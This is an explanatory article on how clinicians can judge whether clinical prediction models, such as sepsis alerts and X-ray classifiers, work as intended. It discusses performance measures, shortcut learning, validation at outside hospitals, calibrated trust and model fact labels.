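# How clinicians can know whether a predictive model works as intended

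## What a clinical predictive model does and what working as intended means

A clinical predictive model is software that turns data about a patient, such as blood results, vital signs or a scan, into a risk, a class or a recommendation. The output may be a probability of death within a year, a label such as "melanoma", or a prompt to consider a treatment. Many of these models come from machine learning, in which a program derives the rule from the records of past patients. The rule is often too large for anyone to check by reading it.

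Developers build the model, and clinical experts who know the disease help to design or review it. Users, mostly doctors and nurses, act on its output for a particular patient. Few of them have seen the code or data behind it, but they still have to decide how much weight to give the output. That decision depends on what the model does on the ward, what counts as doing it properly, and what their confidence should match.

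### One sepsis alert, from record to bedside

Sepsis is a life-threatening disorder in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics and fluids are associated with fewer deaths, so hospitals have reason to want software that monitors every patient for sepsis.

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina launched such a system, Sepsis Watch, in its emergency department in November 2018. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the whole path of an alert. Every five minutes the software pulls new data from the electronic record. The data include items that stay fixed for the visit, such as earlier illnesses, as well as vital signs, laboratory results and drugs given, which change by the hour. Once an hour a neural network combines these data into a risk score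 between 0 and 1. A separate set of rules checks whether the patient already meets the hospital's criteria for sepsis.

A score triggers an alert only when it exceeds a threshold that someone has chosen. The Duke team weighed the share of alerts that would be correct against the number one nurse could handle, which they put at no more than four high-risk alerts an hour. Clinical leaders then reviewed 50 high-risk cases to see whether the threshold made sense. The choice depended partly on staffing, and *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a review of the field, recommends matching thresholds to beds and staff in this way.

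When a patient's score crosses the threshold, a red card appears on a tablet carried by a rapid-response nurse, who looks after deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. The nurse phones the emergency physician, who reviews the patient independently. The patient moves to the treatment list only if the physician confirms the diagnosis, and the software then tracks antibiotics, blood cultures and a lactate test against a three-hour limit. Any judgment of the model should take these two human steps into account, because an alert that is wrong two times in three may justify a phone call but not an automatic prescription.

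### What the performance figures measure

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it.

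A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk should have the outcome. A model can rank patients well by risk and still be very poorly calibrated. The Epic Sepsis Model, sold by a company whose electronic records many American hospitals use, recalculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that a higher score means a higher risk but is not a probability, so a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. An older system, described in *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, paged the charge nurse at a score of 0.05. Its developers warned against a simple interpretation of that figure because models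 of its type have known calibration problems.

Once the hospital has set a threshold, two more measures apply. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the alert fires. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom it does not fire. Lowering the threshold makes the alert fire for more patients with sepsis, but also for more patients without it.

Neither figure answers the question of a nurse whose tablet has just lit up, which is how likely this alert is to be right. The answer is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common sepsis is. Take 1,000 inpatients and a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity:

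| | 50 patients develop sepsis | 20 patients develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 40 | 16 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 4 |
| False alerts | 95 | 98 |
| Correctly silent | 855 | 882 |
| Positive predictive value | 40 of 135, or 30% | 16 of 114, or 14% |

The model is the same in both columns, but an alert in the right-hand column is worth half as much. False alerts come from the large group without sepsis, and a tenth of 950 people is more than four-fifths of 50. In general:

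Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Overall accuracy does not help here, because a program that never raised an alert would be right for 950 of the first 1,000 patients while missing every case of sepsis. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes the same problem in bone marrow samples, where the cells that the diagnosis of myeloma depends on may be only 1 to 15% of those on the slide.

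The worked example holds sensitivity and specificity constant, but in practice they can differ between groups of patients. In a preprint, Tuttle and colleagues examined 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system in Massachusetts. Sepsis occurred in 0.7% of stays by patients under 34 and in 7.0% of stays by those over 69. Only 13.7% of alerts for the older group were correct, against 22.9% for the younger group, even though sepsis was ten times as common among the older patients. This was because specificity fell from 99.2% in the younger group to 67.8% in the older one. Presumably many older patients without sepsis have data that resemble those of patients who have it. A hospital therefore cannot work out its positive predictive value from a published sensitivity and its own sepsis rate, and has to count how many of its own alerts are correct.

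The threshold needed to catch a given share of cases also differs between health systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version of the Epic model across 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. The positive predictive value at those thresholds ranged from 13% to 26%. Each system had tuned the model to its own past patients, so these were strictly four variants of one product, but a nurse who moved from one system to another would see the same name and scale.

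A model's measured performance also depends on how analysts count its alerts. A model that recalculates every 15 minutes can raise many alerts for one patient. When Tuttle and colleagues counted each hospital stay once, 14.5% of flagged stays were flagged correctly, or six false alerts for every true one. When they checked predictions hour by hour and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the figure dropped to about 4%, with 24 false alerts for every true one, and the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. They argue that counting by stay overstates the model's performance, partly because it leaves out false alerts that septic patients trigger long before they fall ill. Their figures come from one regional network and an untuned version of the model. Still, anyone quoting a positive predictive value should be able to say whether it is a share of stays, hourly predictions or something else.

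All of these figures describe groups. In *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, an essay on clinical reasoning, Hanhart and Zohar (2026) insist that an AUROC of 0.96 implies nothing about whether the model has classified a particular patient correctly. They are right about AUROC, since it measures how well the model ranks patients and doesn't give a probability. A positive predictive value measured on similar patients is more useful because it gives the clinician a starting probability to revise after examining the patient.

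### Three conditions for working as intended

A model works as intended when the software computes what its developers specified, the specification serves the clinical purpose, and both hold for the patients the hospital now uses it on. Each condition can fail while the other two hold.

Suppose the specification calls for temperature in Celsius and, after an update, the record system starts to send Fahrenheit. A healthy 37 degrees arrives as 98.6, and the software treats it as an impossible fever. The software no longer does what the design requires, even though the design is sound and the patients are the right ones. Such faults tend to come from the data. The Duke team reconciled changes in data formats just before launch, but still recorded one failure of the data to update during the six-month pilot. They also left one component of the designed model out of the first live version because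 the gain in performance did not justify the engineering work. This was a deliberate trade-off, not a fault, but it meant that the running model differed slightly from the one a clinician might have read about.

The specification can be flawed even when the code follows it. If developers define sepsis as "the physician ordered antibiotics and cultures" and also let the model see antibiotic orders, the model will predict, with excellent discrimination, what the physician has already decided, and its alerts will help nobody. Wong and colleagues checked the second Epic version for a similar weakness by counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The AUROC fell from between 0.82 and 0.92 to between 0.80 and 0.90, which suggests that the model's performance mostly did not depend on clinicians already suspecting sepsis.

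The problem is harder when the labels a model learns from are matters of judgement. Experienced haematologists disagree, for example, about whether a borderline cell in bone marrow counts as a plasma cell. Gitau argues that 94% accuracy against such labels measures agreement with a professional convention, and doesn't mean the model is right about the patient 94% of the time.

Finally, a faithful and well-designed model can be used on the wrong patients. Duke's developers did not train Sepsis Watch to detect sepsis in intensive care. If a hospital used it there, the scores might mean very little, even though the code and the purpose were unchanged. A model can also perform worse simply because it is used outside the developer's own test sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the Epic Sepsis Model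 in outside studies, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Performance can also decline over time, and the model itself can contribute to the decline. Sendak and colleagues warn that an alert may prompt treatment in a patient who then never develops sepsis. That patient's record looks like a false alarm, and a later version of the model will learn from it.

*Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*, a framework for biometric monitoring devices, divides the work in a similar way. The manufacturer checks the raw sensor output, testing the algorithm takes both engineering and clinical expertise, and clinical validation is a separate step. These steps match the three conditions only loosely, but checking a predictive model also requires different expertise at different steps.

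### Trust, reliance and what they should match

Trust is a user's belief that the model will do its job, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is whether the user follows or overrides the output. A user can rely on a model without trusting it. For example, a nurse may doubt a sepsis score and still phone the physician every time because the protocol requires it. Trustworthiness is a property of the model. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines it in terms of a contract, an explicit statement of what people are trusting the model to do. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of doing what the contract states, whether or not anyone believes it is.

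Kelly (2026) tried to write such a contract for health care in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*. The contract includes promises that the model's probabilities will match outcomes, that its performance will hold across the patient groups for which the vendor declares it fit, and that it will signal more uncertainty when a patient is unlike those it learned from. Each promise comes with the evidence that would support it and the event that would count as a breach. The promises mainly concern whether the model performs for the patients at hand, and less whether its developers chose the right thing to predict.

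Research on automation outside medicine had already described how users can go wrong. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) treats misuse and "disuse", the rejection of what automation can do, as two forms of inappropriate reliance. A clinician over-relies on a model by following it when it is wrong and under-relies on it by overriding it when it is right. Lee and See acknowledge that this division is a simplification, and a physician who responds to an alert by checking the patient again after an hour has done something in between. They explain that trust guides reliance when fully understanding the system is impractical, as it usually is for a clinician using a predictive model. They therefore aim for calibrated trust, which rises and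 falls with the model's actual reliability and is separate from the calibration of the model's probabilities.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that it leads to. A commission error is following an incorrect recommendation, and an omission error is missing an event because the system did not flag it. In the ward with 50 septic patients, clinicians could make a commission error on any of the 95 false alerts and an omission error on any of the 10 septic patients for whom no alert fires.

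A hospital should not simply aim for more trust in the alerts. If staff on the same ward trusted them enough to treat all 135 flagged patients, 95 people would get treatment for a disease they did not have. If staff dismissed every alert, they would ignore 40 correct warnings. Staff cannot separate the 40 from the 95 by trusting the alerts more or less overall, so they need some way of telling which alerts to believe. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues give the example of a model that is no better than chance overall but is more often right for one recognisable group of people. Only a user who knows about that group can put the model to use.

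They add that trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. If a doctor believes in a tool because its screen looks polished, the belief would survive any decline in the predictions, so it is unwarranted even when the tool happens to be good. Researchers can test for this by measuring trust, secretly making the model worse or better, and measuring trust again. The change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. A single questionnaire cannot measure this, even if the scores are high.

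In the four weeks before Sepsis Watch launched, its statisticians had little contact with frontline staff. Physicians and nurses who had helped design the system promoted it to their colleagues. Under that test, clinicians can be justified in trusting a model on their colleagues' word, provided those colleagues would stop vouching for it if it got worse. Some of Duke's clinical leaders had at least checked Sepsis Watch's output against real cases.

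*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) concludes that designers should work against both unwarranted trust and unwarranted distrust, though it concedes that its model of trust may be too simple. For clinical AI, Benda, Novak and colleagues (2021), in *Trust in AI*, argue that designers should aim for appropriate reliance. Exposure to a model may not produce such reliance. Ventura and colleagues had 418 members of the British public each judge 15 predictions about skin lesions, and the participants' trust did not move steadily closer to the model's real performance. Clinicians who work with a model for months might do better than lay people who saw so few cases.

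Hanhart and Zohar object to the vocabulary of trust. They adopt an account in which trusting an algorithm means relying on it while relaxing the checks on whatever makes it reliable, so a course in calibrated trust would teach clinicians to stop checking. They prefer "calibrated reliance", but allow that the disagreement may be only about words. It largely is if trust is defined as a belief, since a person can believe that a model works and keep testing it. But their worry about checking applies under either definition. If a clinician's trust matched the model's reliability last month, the clinician would not know from that trust alone that a laboratory feed had since failed.

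## What developers, clinical experts and users can each know

Nobody sees every part of a predictive model, so a clinician's confidence in one has to rest partly on what other people have checked and reported. An engineer who watches the data arrive can easily spot a failed laboratory feed, but a physician who sees only the score probably can't. Other faults are obvious at the bedside but don't appear in the software's logs.

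### What each group can see

Developers can read the code, inspect the training data and rerun the model. This lets them catch overfitting, in which a model fits the quirks of the records it learned from and so does worse on new patients. *The INFLUENCE 3.0 model* (Van Maaren, Hueting and colleagues, 2024) describes a Dutch tool that predicts the return of breast cancer. One of its models predicts cancer in the other breast for women who had drug treatment before surgery. That model had an AUROC of 0.84 on the data it had learned from, but 0.73 after the developers corrected for overfitting. A doctor with only the finished tool could not have calculated that correction.

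*Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) lists other checks that developers can make before any clinical evaluation. Developers can compare predicted risks with outcomes, remove some inputs to see how well the model works with missing data, and train the model on older records and test it on recent ones. They can't claim before then that clinicians will find the model's explanations useful, because showing this requires studies with clinicians.

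Developers often lack medical knowledge. For *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight people who build or introduce AI in health care. One person in the second group said that a developer without much clinical background would struggle to judge which limitations are critical. Clinical experts can judge this better because they know how a disease progresses, how hospitals usually treat it and what an entry in the record tends to mean. But they usually can't tell whether the code does what they asked for, and they may know little about patients at other hospitals.

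Users can observe the patient directly. One clinician told Mingels and colleagues that some people in their sixties function like someone over 70 or even 80, while some 72-year-olds do better than their age suggests. A model that uses only age as an input cannot account for these differences.

Users can't easily judge how often a model is right, because each sees few cases. Suppose a nurse receives ten sepsis alerts in a month. If 30% of alerts are correct in the long run, there is about a 15% chance that at most one of the ten will be correct. If only 14% are correct in the long run, there is about a 15% chance that three or more will be correct. The nurse therefore can't reliably tell from a month's alerts which of the two rates is the true one.

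| | Can see | Usually cannot see | Faults the others are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Code, training data, test results | Why clinicians acted as the data show | Coding errors, overfitting |
| Clinical experts | Disease mechanism, usual treatment, what the records mean | Code, patients at unfamiliar hospitals | Patterns that make no medical sense, a badly chosen outcome |
| Users | The patient, today's treatment, local practice | Code, training data, the overall error rate | Wrong entries, a patient unlike those in the training data |

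### Where knowledge is lost

Some knowledge is lost before development starts. A hospital record may show that a patient went to intensive care without showing why. More is lost when clinical experts explain what they want. They may ask for a warning that a patient is about to deteriorate, but the developer needs an outcome recorded in the database, such as a transfer or a death, which may not match what the experts meant.

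*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) cites Jenna Burrell, who traced the opacity of algorithms to deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical skill among the people affected, and the complexity of machine learning. A hospital that buys a model can face all three at once. The vendor may keep the formula and training data private, the hospital may employ nobody who could interpret them, and the vendor's own engineers may be unable to trace how a neural network reached a score. The hospital could reduce the secrecy through contracts and the skills gap through hiring, though the complexity might remain.

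Kelly assigns responsibility for the evidence at this handover. The vendor or developer produces it, and the hospital's governance team and clinical safety officer verify it when they commission the model, once a year afterwards, and whenever the model or the patients change. This division is sensible, but verification requires analysing local data as well as reading the vendor's figures, and a hospital without the staff to do that still has to rely on the vendor.

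The last handover is from the hospital to its users. The developers whom Mingels and colleagues interviewed described a "language barrier" with clinicians, and many clinicians said that they or their colleagues would not have time to read about a model. Summary documents are meant to help but have their own problems. *Bridging the gap*, a study of breast cancer clinicians, found that they gave slightly more weight to access, cost and practical matters such as ease of use than to discrimination and calibration when deciding whether to start using a model. This would matter less if others had already removed the poor models, but *The majority of 922 prediction models supporting breast cancer* rated 878 of them (95%) at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in how researchers built or tested them could have distorted the results.

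### Asthma and the pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network did best, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that another model, which produced readable rules from the same data, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

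The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide who could go home, patients with asthma would have lost the care that kept their risk low.

Finding this fault required someone who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and who could see the rule. Measuring accuracy on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed it, because those hospitals had treated their asthma patients in the same way. The researchers suspected that the neural network had learned the same pattern and might have learned other dangerous ones that they could not see, so they decided against using it on patients and chose logistic regression.

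Caruana and colleagues later reanalyzed these data from 14,199 patients. They used a type of model that shows the contribution of each variable as a graph, which an expert can inspect and correct. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and so did a history of chest pain or heart disease, probably because those patients also received faster care. The model's AUROC was 0.86, slightly above the 0.85 of a random forest, a standard method that is much harder to interpret.

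The example is old, but the problem affects any model that learns from treated patients and then helps decide whom to treat. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) calls such problems "causal blind spots". A developer may not know about the treatment, and a clinician who does may never see what the model has learned.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

An image model may have no rule that a clinical expert can read. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested neural networks that detect pneumonia, using 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH.

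This difference meant that a network could score well by recognising the hospital and ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues calculated that this ranking alone would give an AUROC of 0.86. They also showed that a network could identify the hospital in more than 99.9% of images from these two sites. One clue was the metal marker that radiographers place in the picture to show left and right, which differed between hospitals. A network trained on images from both sites had an AUROC of 0.93 on new images from the same sites but only 0.82 on images from Indiana.

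A pattern like this is a shortcut, because it predicts the outcome in the training data but is not a medical reason for it. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found the same problem in models that detect COVID-19 in radiographs (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2021). Developers had often taken images of infected patients from one collection and images of uninfected patients from another, so the models could separate the two groups by features such as text markers or the position of the patient's shoulders. The models performed almost perfectly on new images from the same collections but much worse on images from elsewhere.

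No single group was likely to notice that the network was responding to metal markers in the X-rays. The developers saw an excellent AUROC. A radiologist could agree with a prediction of pneumonia without knowing what it was based on. The radiographers knew about the markers but had no reason to think they affected the network's predictions.

Testing a model at another hospital exposes many shortcuts, and Bakumenko and colleagues now include it among the checks that developers should make where they can. DeGrave and colleagues warn that such testing is not enough, because some shortcuts also work at the new hospital. For instance, if staff in most hospitals use portable scanners for the sickest patients, a model that recognises images from portable scanners will do well almost everywhere. To find such a shortcut, someone has to alter the image and see whether the prediction changes.

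### The Epic Sepsis Model at an outside hospital

Some of what Epic knew about its Sepsis Model did not reach the hospitals that bought it. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of American hospitals later used it. Little independent evidence was available until 2021, when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues) examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

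They measured an AUROC of 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of the stays. At the hospital's threshold, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

Part of the gap may come from timing. Wong, Otles and colleagues counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. When they also included scores from the first three hours after onset, the AUROC rose to 0.80, within the range Epic had reported. But by then clinicians may already have begun treatment, so the score would give them little new information. A hospital that saw only the vendor's AUROC could not know how much that figure depended on this choice.

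These results no longer describe the current product. The second version, which hospitals can tune to their own patients, did much better at the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied in 2026, even on scores from before clinicians had begun to order tests or treatment. But a buyer still needs to know how the vendor calculated its AUROC, because the figure can change greatly depending on how analysts count predictions, as it did in the Tufts analysis.

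### A follow-up tool applied to treatment

People can use a model for the wrong decision even when it is accurate, well documented and open to inspection. The INFLUENCE tool estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in the five years after surgery. Dutch guidelines recommend yearly imaging and a physical examination over that period, whatever the patient's risk. The tool's developers wanted to help doctors and patients plan visits according to risk, since a woman at low risk may gain little from frequent visits.

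Mingels and colleagues report that a 2021 paper by Zhao, Larbi and colleagues, *A scoping review of interactive and personalized web-based clinical tools*, applied the tool to a different decision, the choice of primary treatment, and that inadequate treatment recommendations resulted. The review covered 21 tools for breast cancer treatment decisions, and the error shows that researchers who specialise in such tools can mistake a tool's purpose. It is not evidence that anyone received the wrong therapy, because Zhao and colleagues were not treating patients.

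The mistake is easy to make because treatment is one of the inputs. A doctor could enter a patient's details with and without chemotherapy and wrongly read the difference in risk as the benefit of chemotherapy. Women who went without chemotherapy often did so because their tumours looked less dangerous, so their lower rate of recurrence is weak evidence of what would happen if a high-risk patient skipped it. The asthma example had the same problem, except that here the developers had stated the intended use.

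The version in use at the time was also based on a restricted group of patients. Völkel, Hueting and colleagues (2021), in *Improved risk estimation of locoregional recurrence, secondary contralateral tumors and distant metastases*, note that they included no patients who had received drug treatment before surgery, and that 98% of their data came from women with tumours in the two smaller size categories. Both limits would have applied to a woman with a large tumour who was deciding whether to have chemotherapy first.

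Version 3.0, from 2024, fills one of these gaps. Van Maaren and colleagues used records of 10,154 women who had drug treatment before surgery and 49,631 who did not. The predicted risks differed from the observed ones by less than one percentage point on average. The AUROC was 0.77 for recurrence in the same breast or nearby lymph nodes, which the developers call moderate. They also state that nobody should use the model to make treatment decisions. A doctor could not have learned that from the performance figures, because they measure how well the model predicts under the treatment that patients actually received.

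### What clinicians and patients ask for before they trust a model

Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health*, asked people what they would need to know before trusting a model that would predict survival after a patient receives a left ventricular assist device, a pump that helps a failing heart. The team held 40 interviews at six American medical centres in 2021 and analysed 38, with 18 patients, 14 physicians and six nurse coordinators.

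Both physicians and patients cared most about accuracy. Some physicians would accept about 70% while others wanted 90% or more, but they did not all mean the same measure. Some meant the AUROC, and one asked for predictive values. The clinicians in the Dutch interviews also had difficulty interpreting these measures. One said he could work out what such a figure meant each time but could not immediately tell whether it was good.

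The participants asked much more about the data than about the algorithm. They wanted to know who the patients were, how many there were and which device they had received. Hardly anyone minded that the calculation might be impossible to follow. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues therefore distinguish "source explainability" (where a model's data came from) from "function explainability" (how the model processes the data). Most research on explainable AI addresses function explainability.

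One physician pointed out that the national registry contained only patients whom a hospital had already accepted for a pump, so a model trained on it could not predict what would happen to those whom hospitals turned down. Another said that one-year survival at his centre had risen from 75% to above 90% after the team changed how it managed patients. A model trained on national data would probably have been too pessimistic there, and its developers would have had no way of knowing.

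Physicians also said they would look for publication in a respected journal and the approval of colleagues. Patients said their clinical team's endorsement would help, but Kostick-Quenet and colleagues argue that patients do not trust a tool just because their doctors do. Other studies suggest that the doctor's view matters more. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, 14 of 20 patients named validity as a condition for trust, but eight said they would trust the tool as long as their doctor did. The men interviewed for *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* based their trust in AI largely on good experiences with health professionals. If many patients rely on their clinician's judgment in this way, they will also adopt any unfounded belief the clinician has about a tool.

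These statements describe what people would want, and the heart-pump model was still at an early stage at the time of the interviews. All but one of the patients already had a pump and so were not facing the decision. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether people who list sensible criteria then apply them.

### Agreement with one's own reasoning

One physician in the heart-pump study wanted a model to use the same variables he would. Another said it would be hard to go against his "clinical gut decision" if he could not see why the model disagreed. Kelly calls this kind of confidence intrinsic trust, which clinicians gain when they can interpret a model's output and it fits their own reasoning. Extrinsic trust rests on outside evidence that the model performs reliably. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues had earlier drawn a similar distinction for AI in general.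 In Kelly's account, intrinsic trust gets clinicians to engage with a model, but hospitals should base the decision to deploy it on extrinsic trust.

Agreement between a clinician and a model can be good evidence that a diagnosis is right, but only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each is right about 80 of every 100 patients on a yes-or-no diagnosis. If their errors are independent, both will be right about 64 patients and both wrong about four, so they will agree on 68 patients and be right about 94% of those. If they share more of their errors, so that both are right about 72 patients and both wrong about 12, they will be right in only 86% of the cases where they agree. If they share every error, they will always agree and still be right only 80% of the time, so the clinician learns nothing from the model's agreement.

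A model and clinicians are likely to make the same errors when the model learns from clinicians' diagnoses or when both lack the same information. Hildt describes a model used in Copenhagen that analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. The model and the dispatchers missed the same patients, although the model missed fewer. When neither identified a possible arrest, their agreement was therefore less reassuring than agreement between two independent assessments would have been. In a randomised trial, the alerts did not significantly increase the number of arrests that dispatchers recognised, possibly because the dispatchers did not trust the tool or because it raised many false alarms.

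Disagreement between a model's reasons and a doctor's can be more useful than agreement. People investigated the asthma rule because it contradicted what every doctor knew. Sometimes such an investigation will show that the model has found something new. Agreement means little, since many poor models also use age and blood pressure as a doctor would.

A physician who follows a model only when it supports the decision he has already made will make the same decisions he would make without it. The model can improve his care only when its output supports a different decision, and in those cases he needs a reason other than agreement to trust it.

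### Whether reliability is enough without understanding

Some philosophers, including London (2019) in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argue that evidence of reliability is reason enough to rely on a model, even if nobody understands how it works. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that how lithium works in mood disorders is still uncertain. Medical theories are often incomplete, and some treatments that made sense in theory turned out to be useless or harmful. London therefore considers careful testing of a model's accuracy at a defined task more important than an explanation of its output.

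Durán and Jongsma (2021) make a related argument in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They hold that a person is justified in believing a model's output if the process that produced it is reliable, even if nobody follows the calculation itself. The grounds for calling the process reliable include technical verification and validation, robustness tests, expert judgment and a history of successful use. They add that whether a doctor should act on a prediction depends not only on whether believing it is justified but also on ethical considerations, including what the patient values.

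One reason for wanting more than this, according to Hildt, is that a person who uses a black box has no idea how it reached its output and can only decide whether to rely on it. Knowing that a model is reliable on average does not help a doctor recognise the patients for whom it is wrong. Defenders of London's view can answer that drug trials also report averages, and that a doctor who knows what kinds of patients were in a trial can still use those averages sensibly.

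The comparison with drugs is weaker when a model is moved to a new hospital. An aspirin tablet has the same chemistry in every hospital, whereas a model's inputs depend on local scanners, laboratories and treatment practices. The X-ray networks were reliable at the hospitals that had supplied their training images and much less so in Indiana. Someone who understood what the networks were responding to could have predicted this, but not from their record alone.

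The asthma case is harder to assign to either side. The pneumonia models were accurate by the usual test, and researchers discovered the danger only through a readable rule. London's side can point out that the researchers had shown only that the models predicted deaths under existing care, and had never tested what would happen if hospitals used them to send patients home. But the researchers learned from the readable rule why such a test would have been dangerous to run. Caruana and colleagues' later model also suggests that hospitals can sometimes have a model that experts can read without giving up accuracy.

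However, an explanation is useful only if it accurately describes the model. Hildt describes a study of three neural networks that classified brain scans for signs of Alzheimer's disease. Each was more than 82% accurate, and the researchers used the same method to show which brain regions had influenced each network's output. These regions only partly overlapped between networks. Either the networks relied on different evidence or the method described them poorly, and a clinician looking at one of the resulting images could not have told which.

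London's argument is strongest for users. A nurse with a sepsis alert has no time to study a neural network, and good evidence of how the alert performs in similar patients will help her more than a partial explanation of how the network works. The argument is weaker for developers and clinical experts, who have to decide what to test. They are more likely to test for a dangerous pattern if they can see what the model has learned.

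## What a clinician is told about a model, and what the rules require

A nurse who receives a sepsis alert could read a single page about the model behind it, if one exists. A team at Duke designed such a page in 2020. Since January 2025, US rules have required vendors of hospital record software to make much of the same information available to users. The US government is withdrawing that requirement on 28 December 2026, partly because it has found no public evidence that anyone used the information.

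### The Model Facts label, item by item

The page grew out of a question about another Duke model, which estimated a patient's risk of dying in hospital. Its developers wanted it to prompt early conversations about goals of care and palliative care. At a planning meeting, someone asked whether the hospital could also use it to decide who should go to intensive care. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) recall in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* that the team did not immediately see the danger. They recognized it when they thought of the pneumonia model that had rated asthma as protective, because a patient's low predicted risk of death may likewise depend on receiving intensive care. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, a study of the mortality model, includes a one-page fact sheet that warns against this use.

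The "Model Facts" label that followed is laid out like a food or drug label. Sendak and colleagues illustrate it with a sepsis model.

The label begins with the model's name, the hospital and the version. A clinician can use these to check that the label describes the model now running on her ward. If the hospital has updated the software but not the label, the figures further down may no longer apply. The version number doesn't show what changed, so the designers also want every user to have access to a record of changes.

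The section on uses and directions describes the decision the developers meant the model to support and the patients they built it for. That information would have answered the question about intensive care and helped the researchers who mistook the INFLUENCE follow-up tool for a guide to treatment. But a clinician can't conclude from a stated purpose that the model achieves it. A model may predict death accurately while the conversations it is supposed to prompt happen no earlier. Sendak and colleagues complain that people often confuse good statistical performance with a benefit to care.

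The description of the target population lets a clinician rule out some patients at once, such as a child when the developers studied only adults. It is less useful for an unusual patient who fits it. Suppose developers tested a sepsis model on 10,000 adults, of whom 1% were on dialysis, and 7% of the dialysis patients developed sepsis. Any claim about how well the model detects sepsis in dialysis patients would then rest on seven cases, which a clinician could not learn from a label that gave only the total number of patients.

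A clinician can use the list of inputs to work out what information a model lacks. A model that uses only vital signs, laboratory results and drugs has no information about how the patient looks or what his wife has just said about him. The clinician can also check the inputs for data-entry errors. But the list doesn't show how each input affects the score. "History of asthma" would look sensible in a list of inputs for a pneumonia model, and a clinician reading the list would not guess that it lowered the predicted risk.

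The validation results need the most care. The sample label includes both the AUROC and the positive predictive value, although Sendak and colleagues write that the AUROC does not help someone who has just received an alert decide what to do. The positive predictive value is more useful, but only if it comes from the clinician's own hospital. Sendak and colleagues compare it to data on antibiotic resistance, which hospitals collect locally because resistance varies by place, and they want a new label whenever another hospital adopts the model.

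Even a local figure can be less certain than it looks. A label could say "30% of alerts were correct" whether the count was 30 of 100 or 300 of 1,000. With 100 alerts, the long-run share could plausibly lie between about 21% and 39%; with 1,000, the range narrows to about 27% to 33%. A clinician would need the number of alerts to judge how uncertain the figure is, and the dates to know whether it is still current.

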